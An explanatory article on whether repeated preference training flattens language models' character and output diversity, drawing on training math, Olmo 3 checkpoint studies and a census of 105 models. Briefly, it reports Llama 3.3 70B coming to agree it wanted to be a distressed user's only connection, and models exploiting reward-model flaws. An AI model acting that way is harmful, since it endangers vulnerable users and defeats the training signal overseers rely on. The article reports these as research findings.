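# Does repeated training on user feedback wash out a language model's character?

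## How feedback training works and what it could erase

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude keep changing after their release. Their developers collect people's reactions to the answers, train the model to give more of what people liked, and release the new version, often under the same name. A model also has a character, in the loose sense that its answers show the same tendencies across topics. One model may be candid, for example, and another warm and a little long-winded. It is an open question whether repeated training on preferences wears these traits away and pulls each model toward a manner that most people like well enough.

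Suppose a chatbot's character includes dry humour, and it makes a deadpan remark in three answers out of ten. When someone asks how to descale a kettle, it recommends soaking it in vinegar for an hour and adds that the kettle has put up with a lot. Some readers enjoy the remark and others find it in the way. When people compare the same answer with and without the joke, a modest majority picks the plain version. The effect of several updates based on those choices depends on how the training works, and whether that effect counts as losing character depends on what one means by the term.

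### From text predictor to updated chatbot

Every chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict the next piece of text. A base model has no settled manner, so if a document opens in the voice of a pirate, the model continues in that voice. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. If three in ten of the examples contain a deadpan remark, roughly three in ten of the model's answers will too. SFT begins to give the model a default persona, the manner it shows when nobody has asked it to play a character.

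Preference tuning, the next stage, makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices by scoring each answer. In the usual set-up, the gap between two scores determines the predicted odds that people prefer one answer to the other, so a gap of 0.5 means a 62% to 38% split. The chatbot then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more common. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model, by adjusting the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

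Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers publish the intermediate stages of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that one version with seven billion parameters learned from about 2.3 million example answers, then about 200,000 preference pairs, and finally about 105,000 prompts in a stage of reinforcement learning. That last stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Jokes can't be checked that way, so the model's humour depends mostly on the examples and preferences.

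A round is one full cycle of collecting feedback, training the model and releasing it. Users' reactions to the released model can become feedback for the next round. The developer starts that round's training from either the released model or an earlier one.

### Who supplies the preferences

"Feedback" covers several different signals. User feedback comes from people using the product, who might click a thumbs-up or simply keep talking. It is easy to collect and reflects real needs, but it gives limited information. Users usually rate one answer without seeing an alternative, and ratings come only from people who bother to click. If an answer contains both a joke about a kettle and advice about vinegar, a thumbs-up doesn't show which one the user liked.

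Paid annotators work more deliberately. They compare two answers to someone else's problem side by side, often with written guidelines. They also disagree, especially on matters of taste. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people independently judging each item. Reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters, even when overall quality was comparable. Humour is surely one of those cases, and a standard reward model combines the ratings of people who liked a joke and people who disliked it into one score.

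An AI judge can replace the human one entirely. A GPT model's judgments produced some of the preference pairs used to train Olmo 3's Instruct version. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has used AI judgment to train traits into its models. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* quotes an account of the method by Amanda Askell, who worked on it. The model writes questions relevant to a chosen trait, answers them, and then ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait, with no human data. The training is much the same as ordinary preference tuning, but the answers are ranked by a different standard, so a trait such as humour would move in a different direction.

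### Three losses that can come apart

People who complain that a model has become bland are mixing up at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Diversity loss is a fall in the variety of answers that one model gives to the same prompt. In the extreme case, mode collapse, the model gives practically the same answer every time. Convergence means that different models' answers become more similar to one another. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the two as "intra-model repetition" and "inter-model homogeneity". The remaining loss is the weakening of a particular trait, as when a drily funny model becomes less so.

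Each of these changes can happen alone. Suppose a chatbot has come to answer every question about kettles with the same remark about limescale and mortality. Its answers no longer vary, but they are as funny as ever and no other company's model talks like that, so it has low diversity and a lot of character.

Two chatbots might each have a wide range of dry jokes, but different ones. If training on shared data gives both the same equally wide range, they have converged, though each is as varied and as funny as before. A developer might instead remove the deadpan remarks from one model, which then takes up a whimsical manner that no competitor has. Someone who cared about that model's dry humour would have lost it, even though its answers are as varied as before and no closer to those of other models.

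All of these are changes between versions of a model. Drift within one long conversation is different because the model's parameters don't change, and a new conversation starts from the same ones. Lambert recounts an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which the open model Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Its internal activity moved away from the pattern typical of its assistant persona, and by the sixteenth turn it was agreeing that it wanted to be the user's only connection. A user who finds that a chatbot has stopped joking after two hours has therefore learned very little about what the last update did.

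### How researchers put numbers on variety and character

Most measures of variety begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning as a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Mean embedding distance is the average distance over all pairs of answers. For example, if two of three answers are identical and the third is at distance 0.6 from both, the pair distances are 0, 0.6 and 0.6, and the mean is 0.4.

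The average difference between pairs of answers is easy to compute, but it rises more and more slowly as the number of kinds of answer grows. If a model's answers fall evenly into two completely dissimilar kinds, the average is 0.5. With four kinds it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875. Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out this weakness in *The Vendi Score* and propose a measure that doubles when the number of kinds doubles. It uses the similarities between all pairs of answers to calculate an effective number of different answers. If all the answers are identical, the score is 1; if *n* answers have nothing in common, it is *n*. A sample of 90 identical answers and 10 copies of a wholly different one scores about 1.4, because the second kind is rare.

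The Vendi score is based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random draw is. A model that jokes in half its answers has an entropy of one bit for style, the same as a fair coin. If 90% of its answers are plain and 10% are humorous, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if all are plain, it is zero. Jiang and colleagues also measure the entropy of 25 annotators' verdicts, which is high when the annotators split and low when they agree.

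The choice of diversity measure can matter. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures on collections of texts and of simulated points, varying the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance was the most widely used measure, but several others did better on all three, and one based on the entropy of a graph did best overall. The kettle example involves only evenness, because there are two styles throughout and training changes how often each appears.

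The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* is about what its similarity scores should be compared with. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from each model and found that the average similarity between answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. These scores look very high compared with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which were only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the same models using a stricter comparison. They looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded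 0.8 two to three times as often, so the stricter comparison doesn't account for all of the similarity. But much of the apparent sameness came from answering the same question in the same language and format, and neither group measured how varied human answers would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also show that an effective number can change a lot depending on which answers are counted. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.2. But some answers gave several metaphors, and among those that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the models look less inventive.

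None of this measures humour, so researchers also use judged trait strength, where a person or another model reads each answer and scores it for the trait, say from 0 to 10. If three answers in ten score 8 and the rest score 0, the average is 2.4. Ten faintly wry answers could also average 2.4, so it helps to report how often the trait appears alongside how strong it is. A model that makes the same good joke in all ten answers averages 8, but its effective number of answers is 1, as in the eccentric case described earlier.

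### What the penalty on drift does to a trait

Developers who train against a reward model usually do not let the chatbot chase the score freely. It would find odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, often the version from which the training started. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

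where β (beta) sets how much straying costs. The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence: over the answers that the new model gives, it is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the reference model's. If nothing has changed, all the ratios are 1 and the divergence is zero.

This problem has an exact solution, which several groups have derived:

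new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference". A large β barely changes the old probabilities, while a small one concentrates probability on the best-scoring answers. DPO starts from the same solution, so the same arithmetic applies, at least to an idealised version of that method.

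In the kettle example, the reference model gives humorous answers 30% of the time and plain answers 70% of the time. The reward model scores plain answers 0.5 higher, which corresponds to the earlier 62-to-38 preference, and β is also 0.5. The weight of plain answers is therefore multiplied by exp(0.5 / 0.5), or about 2.72, and rises from 0.70 to 1.90. The weight of humorous answers stays at 0.30, so after rescaling their share is 0.30 / 2.20, or 13.6%.

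The best compromise, 13.6% humour, scores higher than either extreme. If humour scores 0 and plain style 0.5, a model that never changed would get an average reward of 0.35 with no penalty. A model that stopped using humour entirely would get a reward of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.18, leaving 0.32, which is less than the unchanged model gets. At 13.6% humour, the reward is 0.43 and the penalty is 0.04, for a total of 0.39. The penalty preserves some of the humour, but a mild preference for plain style still removes more than half of it.

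The effect of further rounds depends on which model serves as the reference. If the reference and the reward both stay fixed, the model is already at its optimum, and more training leaves humour at 13.6%. If the developer uses each new release as the next reference, each round applies the same preference to the remaining humour, reducing it further.

| Round | Plain style rewarded, reference fixed | Plain style rewarded, reference reset | Humour rewarded, reference reset |
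|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% | 54% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 5.5% | 76% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 2.1% | 90% |

Each reset divides the odds of a joke by another 2.72. Three rounds with resets have exactly the same effect as one round with β cut to a third, so updates that each seem gentle to a developer can add up to a harsh one. Resets occur in practice. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang et al. (2026) repeatedly update the reference as part of their method, though they train for mathematical reasoning rather than tone.

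The last column uses the same numbers with the sign of the reward reversed, so that people prefer the jokes by 62 to 38, and humour takes over. The formula amplifies whichever style the reward favours and has no built-in pull toward blandness. A model whose users mildly enjoy deadpan remarks would, after three rounds, make them in most of its answers. The effective number of styles starts at 1.84. When plain style is rewarded, it falls steadily to 1.11. When humour is rewarded, it first rises to 1.99, as the two styles become equally common, and then falls to 1.40. Repeated resets eventually reduce variety whether humour takes over or nearly disappears.

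In theory, the trait never disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives some probability to every answer to which the reference model gave any, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee holds, but the trait can still become rare. Someone who reads ten answers has a 97% chance of seeing at least one joke if 30% of answers are humorous, but only a 19% chance if 2.1% are.

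This simplified example assumes that the preference stays at 62 to 38, though people might tire of plain answers once they get little else. It also gives each style a single reward, whereas a real reward model might reward a joke about a kettle and penalise one about a diagnosis. Training would then teach the model when to joke, and a single average for humour would not show that change.

### Whether the target has a single peak

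A β of 0.5 against a reward gap of 0.5 is a fairly strong penalty. With β at 0.05 and everything else unchanged, one round would leave humour in about one answer in 50,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under common settings, even perfectly successful training with unlimited computing power and good data would often not produce a diverse model, because the optimum itself has a single peak. In the paper, a target counts as having many peaks only if all the high-reward answers have high probability.

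The argument compares two answers at a time. At the optimum, the log odds of one answer over the other equal their log odds in the reference model plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. Two situations then lead to a single peak.

One is a weak penalty combined with rewards that differ. With β at 0.001, a value the paper describes as common, a reward gap of just 0.1 between two answers that were equally likely at the start makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, so in practice only one answer is left. The effect depends on the ratio of the gap to β, so β values from training runs with differently scaled rewards are not directly comparable.

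In the other situation, two answers earn exactly the same reward, and their relative odds stay what they were in the reference model, however weak or strong the penalty β is. If the reference strongly favoured one of two equally rewarded correct answers, the target does too. GX-Chen and colleagues see this as a defect because they want training to bring out rare correct solutions. But the same property can preserve a character trait. If the reward model is truly indifferent to humour, the optimum leaves humour at 30%.

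Between these cases, β determines which answer is more likely. When the rarer answer has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at one value of β. In the kettle example, that value is 0.59 if people prefer the jokes by 0.5. A stronger penalty keeps plain style ahead even though people like it less, while a weaker one lets humour overtake it. The group's 2026 revision, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, limits its claim to what such settings "tend to" produce, so the title overstates the theorem.

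The group's simplest experiment asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of penalties and random starts, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training. The formula does not fully explain this result. Equal rewards should have left the odds between 1 and 2 unchanged, so unless the untrained model already wrote 1 nearly every time, something in the training added to the collapse.

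*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes a possible mechanism. In ordinary reward maximisation, the push an answer receives is its advantage over the average reward multiplied by its current probability. Suppose plain and humorous answers are equally good, and both score 0.2 above an average lowered by some botched answers. If roughly 70% of answers are plain and 30% are humorous, the plain style gets a push of 0.14 and the humorous style gets 0.06. The plain style becomes more common relative to the humorous one, although nobody prefers it. If this happens in chatbots, a trait could fade merely because it was in the minority. Only a penalty for drifting from the original model counteracts this effect, and with enough training to reach its optimum, it would restore the original odds between the two styles.

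*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the direction in which training measures divergence. It argues that the usual "reverse" form of KL lets a model settle on one good region of answers and ignore the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models too simple to match a target with several peaks, and that a flexible model can match one using either direction of KL. The disagreement therefore depends on how flexible a language model is. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes the case where the model cannot represent the ideal target. A small β then drives the model toward an ever narrower set of acceptable answers, even though the ideal target preserves the reference model's variety among them.

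According to Lambert, developers of models that use software tools have been dropping the penalty, and the recipes for two large language models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it. Those recipes are for tasks whose results can be checked. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes training with the penalty as mainly of interest where results can't be checked and a model can exploit flaws in the reward, as with tone and humour. Lambert adds that even without a penalty, a model that learns from its own answers tends to stay fairly close to where it began.

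In the experiment closest to ordinary chat, diversity fell much less than in the one with the two numbers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real user requests, using a reward model to score its answers. Before training, it gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer per prompt. After training with two standard algorithms, the averages were 3.96 and 3.88, with a margin of error of about 0.25, so the difference could be chance. Embedding-based diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while the variety of wording increased. A modified reward, designed to give every good answer equal probability, raised the average number of distinct answers to between 4.1 and 4.6. The small changes under the standard algorithms could mean that training stopped well short of its single peak, or that the reward model rated many different answers about equally.

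## Where variety is lost in training: the Olmo 3 checkpoints

In GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, training against a reward model barely reduced the variety of a small model's answers. Yet people who use chatbots keep noticing how alike the answers are. Either heavier preference tuning reduces variety more than that experiment did, or the variety is lost at some other stage of training. For years people usually attributed the loss to RLHF, partly because of a blog post about a model that, it later emerged, had not been trained with RLHF.

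### How RLHF got the blame

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes as Janus, compares two OpenAI models, davinci, which Janus treated as the base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer, often giving the next word a probability above 99%. When Janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely words more of a chance, didn't bring back useful variety, since little changed at 1.4 and the text soon became incoherent at 1.9.

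Janus attributed all this to RLHF and later issued a correction. In the comments under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a reader quotes OpenAI's description of how text-davinci-002 was actually trained, which was by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. So human preferences did shape the model, but only by selecting examples for it to imitate. Jan Leike of OpenAI told another commenter that the model answers came from a mix of earlier trained models. If RLHF had shaped some of those, text-davinci-002 could have picked up its effects by imitating their answers.

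Researchers at Conjecture, the company where Janus had done the work, later gave the number prompt to text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. They report in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* that the strong bias toward 97 was gone. One commenter was unconvinced, having found it far harder to change what kind of poem the newer model wrote than the older one. The same commenter pointed out that word-by-word probabilities can miss sameness on a larger scale, since a model might have many options at every word and still end every story with a wedding party.

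In a more controlled comparison, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter models to summarise text. The RLHF versions' summaries varied less than the SFT versions' in both wording and meaning, as Shypula, Li and colleagues recount in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025). This is good evidence that RLHF can reduce variety, but it doesn't show how much SFT had already removed. Later studies differed on which stage reduced variety most. According to Karouzos and colleagues, one traced sameness in stories to DPO, another traced it in creative tasks to the reward step, and a third traced it in reasoning to SFT.

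### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to compare training stages within one model. One is the base model. Three are successive stages of Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three are stages of Instruct, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. The 15 tasks ranged from school mathematics to short stories, and each version answered every prompt 16 times. The main measure of variety was mean embedding distance, and for Think they compared only the final answers.

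The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of its variety. The developers trained it again on a different set of about 2.2 million examples, after which the total loss was only 38%. On the median task, this second SFT restored 40% of what the first had removed.

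That recovery varied widely by task, with little or no gain in those closest to ordinary chat. The group's figures imply that the second SFT restored more than half of the lost variety in summaries, but only about 16% in answers to open-ended instructions and 12% in stories. For a set of requests from real chatbot users, the second SFT reduced variety further.

The 23% average for DPO is similarly misleading, because much of it comes from tasks such as summarising news articles (53%) and predicting what a program will print (63%). DPO removed only 9% for stories and 2% for the users' requests, because SFT had already removed 49% and 61% respectively. So SFT was the biggest step in both lines for the kinds of prompt that matter most to a chatbot's manner.

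Think lost little variety at DPO because its answers already varied little. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are nearly uniform, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it would have written anyway, so the training signal is weak. Instruct's answers were more varied before DPO, and DPO reduced that variety.

The RL stage, which used checkable rewards, had only small effects. More than half of Instruct's average loss of variety at this stage comes from one set of school mathematics problems, where training concentrated probability on the dominant solution method. RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks, because those models had barely become assistants. They solved between 50% and 61% of the same mathematics problems, against 93% for Think, and an AI judge rated their stories no higher than the base model's. Their training didn't reward good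 stories, so they kept writing much as the base model did. RLHF with a reward model that scores tone could have quite different effects.

### Two teachers or many

Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explains why Think and Instruct lost variety at different stages. Think's SFT examples came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model that imitates two similar teachers ends up with roughly their range. If both always recommend vinegar for descaling a kettle, the student will rarely mention lemon juice. Instruct's examples came from more sources, including three generations of GPT models, and the researchers credit that breadth for the variety Instruct regained.

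This is plausible, but nobody changed the number of teachers while holding everything else fixed. Instruct's data also left out the written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model may restore some variety whatever the new data is. The benefit also didn't last: after DPO and RL, Instruct had slightly less variety than Think.

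They did test one rival explanation, that Think's answers vary less because writing out the reasoning first leads it toward a single answer. They made Think skip its reasoning and report that variety didn't recover on any task. Their figures support this for mathematics and code but not for summaries. On one set of Reddit posts, the average distance between summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the extra variety may come from bad summarising.

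### Fewer ideas in more words

The answers lost variety in meaning but hardly any in vocabulary. Averaged over the tasks, the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while a count of distinct phrases, adjusted for length, held steady or rose. The contrast was clearest in stories, where Think's mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and its phrase score rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

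The same advice about vinegar can be worded in hundreds of ways. Imitating millions of fluent examples teaches a model many phrasings but doesn't require it to vary the content of its answers. Part of the rise in the phrase score probably comes from reduced repetition. Base models often get stuck repeating the same few sentences, as the completions in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* illustrate, and this lowers any count of distinct phrases. Training that stops the repetition would raise the score even if the content became no more varied.

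The stories also improved. An AI judge preferred both finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, though the effective number of different stories per prompt had dropped from 6.9 to 2.6. A reader who asks for one story gets a better one, and would have to ask for several to notice that they follow a formula.

### Wrong answers and real narrowing

Some of the variety lost in training is just bad answers. If a base model suggests vinegar in half its answers and bleach or sandpaper in the rest, training that removes the bad advice makes the answers more alike, which is harmless. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on tasks with checkable answers, once across all 16 answers and once across only the correct ones. Any drop among the correct answers can't come from removing mistakes.

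The share of the drop that the group attributes to real narrowing differed a lot between tasks. It was 83.4% for IFEval, which consists of requests with a checkable condition, such as a required format. It was 38% for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10% for another set of programming problems. The averages they publish for the finished Think model imply higher figures for IFEval and MBPP. On IFEval, distance fell by 0.153 among all answers and by 0.146 among correct ones, so the drop among correct answers was about 95% of the overall drop. The same calculation for MBPP gives about 65%.

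The order of the two tasks is the same either way. This makes sense because an IFEval answer counts as correct if it meets the stated condition, whatever else it says, so removing errors can explain little of the narrowing on that task. The MBPP figure is less reliable. The comparison needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, and the base model got only 19% of its attempts right, so its score is based on the problems that were easiest for it.

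Real narrowing makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. Two versions of the model each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised one version's score by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7. The version that gained more had about twice the variety among its correct answers.

Shypula and colleagues take the argument about quality further and conclude that preference tuning can increase useful variety, which seems to contradict the rest of this literature. They count an answer only if it is good enough and different in meaning from the others. For the 108 open-ended programming tasks, a program is good enough if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input, and two programs are the same if they always return the same results. For the 100 story prompts, an AI judge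 assessed quality and similarity.

In their programming tasks, Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning reduced variety among the good programs, but produced so many more good ones that the total number of different good programs rose. Suppose a base model writes 20 programs, of which 4 run, and all 4 do different things. A tuned model also writes 20, of which 16 run, but those 16 do only 10 different things. The tuned model's working programs include more duplicates, but it has still produced 10 different ones, compared with the base model's 4. The preference-tuned models also scored higher on the combined measure of quality and variety in stories.

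The two groups largely agree about what happens but differ over what to count. Shypula and colleagues' comparison is also less controlled, because some of the models they compare come from different developers. For example, the Llama 2 chat model, trained with RL, came from Meta, while the SFT model beside it came from the separate Tülu project. Their measure suits someone who wants 20 usable ideas, but it is less useful for studying character, because someone must first decide which answers are good enough to count. A deadpan remark about a kettle isn't an error, but a judge who finds it distracting might mark the answer down, and losing the joke would then look like an improvement in quality.

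### Preferences the base model already had

Olmo 3 at seven billion parameters is only one model, but another method points to the same stage. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave models 96 prompts that call for one word, such as a request to name a tree, so the answers can be compared without judging phrasing or using embeddings. Parikh measured how far the answers of several open models were, at each training stage, from the pooled answers of 105 other models. The distance is in bits, and each extra bit means the answers are half as likely among the other models. The table also gives the entropy of each model's own answers, so it covers both convergence and diversity loss.

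| Model and measure (bits) | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, distance from other models | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, entropy of its own answers | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Olmo 3 7B, distance from other models | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Olmo 3 7B, entropy of its own answers | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B, distance from other models | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |
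| Tülu 3 8B, entropy of its own answers | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

In all three pipelines, SFT is by far the largest step on both measures. In Tülu, DPO and RL moved the model slightly away from the others. But Parikh cites a study by Liu that used a different measure and traced the sameness of a model's own answers to preference tuning.

A base model asked to name a tree may not answer at all, so part of what it learns in SFT is simply to reply. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities each model assigned to the few answers the other models gave most often. The base models already ranked the most common of these first in 56% to 68% of categories, where chance would give 17%. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT strengthened the preference, raising the most common answer's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

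In one small exception to the pattern, SFT introduced a quirk and the later stages reduced it. When Parikh asked for any word at all, the 32-billion-parameter base model never gave "serendipity", a favourite of many chatbots, in 199 valid answers. After SFT, it was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO cut that to 7% and RL to 2%.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that SFT mostly brings out preferences the base model already had. They began with four Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models and 100 open-ended prompts. After SFT, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.7 for most prompts, and DPO and RL raised it only modestly. Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs of different ideas also scored about 0.7, so that level is weak evidence. The small later increases are better evidence, as is the finding that nearly the same prompts had the most uniform answers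 after SFT and at the end of training.

Their experiments with metaphors test the idea more directly. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they planned to test. The metaphors taught the model only the form "one thing is another", but the model still had a favourite image for four of the five topics.

Next they added one metaphor for each topic. When it was the model's most common image for that topic, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it was the sixth most common, it appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model didn't adopt food images, such as time as a sandwich, at all, and it still described time as a river in 48% of answers.

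Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own follow-up is evidence against the second claim, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times, and seven examples are less than 1% of the training set. A developer who wants a drily funny chatbot can supply thousands of examples. The experiment covers only five topics and one base model. It shows that training against a base model's tendencies takes more examples than training with them, but the number required still seems small.

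They also found that a base model's output can become less varied without further training. Given only the opening of a metaphor, the Llama base model compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. The Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared time to a thief instead, in 85% and 76% of theirs.

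Much of a base model's variety comes from its having no settled voice, and some of that variety disappears as soon as the model writes like an assistant. SFT makes the assistant's voice permanent, so the stage at which the Olmo models lost most of their variety also gave them a default persona. Having a character at all involves some narrowing, which accounts for part of Think's 62% loss.

### Training without users

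Other models and automatic checks supplied most of the training signal for these Olmo models, and none of it came from thumbs-up clicks by users of a released chatbot. Each line also went through the stages only once, apart from Instruct's second SFT. The experiments trace how a chatbot's manner first forms, whereas an update after release starts from a model whose answers already vary little. If Karouzos and colleagues are right that preference tuning has little effect on answers that are already uniform, such an update would remove little further variety, though it could still replace one manner with another.

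## Whether successive releases grow more alike: a test of 105 models

The Olmo checkpoints come from training one model once, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have trained and released chatbots many times. If each round of preference tuning nudges a model toward what most people like, the answers of GPT, Claude and Gemini should become more alike with each release.

Parikh's one-word census, which found that most of Olmo's move toward other models came from SFT, also covers successive releases. Between July and early October 2026, Parikh gave 105 models from more than 20 developers the same 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each.

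### Scoring a one-word answer

Parikh's score for distance, called surprisal, compares each answer with those of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂ [(times the others gave this answer + 1) / (number of their answers + number of distinct answers)]

The added terms keep the score finite when no other model gave the same answer. The prompt "Pick a word" drew 816 answers, with 122 different words. "Serendipity" came up 372 times and "lantern" 24 times. Suppose one model answered "serendipity" seven times and "lantern" once. The other models then gave 808 answers, of which 365 were "serendipity" and 23 were "lantern". Each "serendipity" scores −log₂((365 + 1)/(808 + 122)), or 1.35 bits, and the "lantern" scores 5.28, so the model averages 1.84 bits on this prompt. A word that no other model gave would score 9.86 bits.

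A model's overall score is the average over all its answers to all the prompts. A low score means the model tends to give the same answers as the other models. A score of 1 bit means, roughly, that its typical answer makes up half of the other models' answers.

### How much the models agree

Oak made up 95% of the answers for a tree, hammer 95% for a tool and carrot 92% for a vegetable. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Even for the prompt "Pick a word", which names no category, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Agreement was weaker for categories with no obvious example. Honesty, the most common answer for a virtue, made up only 23%.

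Word frequency doesn't explain this. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. The instruction to answer in one word doesn't explain it either, because oak still led with 95% when Parikh dropped that instruction and took the first answer in each reply. Models that don't give the favourite also tend to agree on the runner-up. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard.

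People agree with one another much less than the models do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples for psychologists around 2004, counting only the first item each student gave. The top answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named oak first as a tree. The one clear exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States and the models did so twice in 820 answers.

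The comparison is not closely matched because the students wrote long lists and the models gave one word. The students were also a narrow group, but a broader one would probably have varied more and widened the gap.

### Release histories

To look for change over time, Parikh put the releases of six families in order. The table gives some of the scores in bits.

| Family | Early release | Lowest score | Recent release |
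|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 2.06 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Gemini (Google) | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) | 1.13 (3.6 Flash) | 1.20 (3.8 Flash) |
| Grok (xAI) | 1.82 (4.20) | 1.17 (4.5) | 1.20 (4.7) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1.98 (2.5 72B) | 1.20 (3.8 2.4T) | 1.20 (3.8 2.4T) |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.29 (3 Haiku) | 1.00 (Opus 4.5) | 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 1.92 (R1) | 1.61 (v3-0324) | 1.81 (v4-pro) |

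GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen all became more conformist, though not smoothly. GPT's score fell to 1.28 by GPT-5.5, rose to between 1.60 and 1.99 for the three versions of GPT-5.6, then reached a new low for the family with GPT-6.1 Sol. Nearly all of Grok's decline happened by version 4.5, and its score has been flat since. The Qwen 3 releases scored between 1.20 and 1.57.

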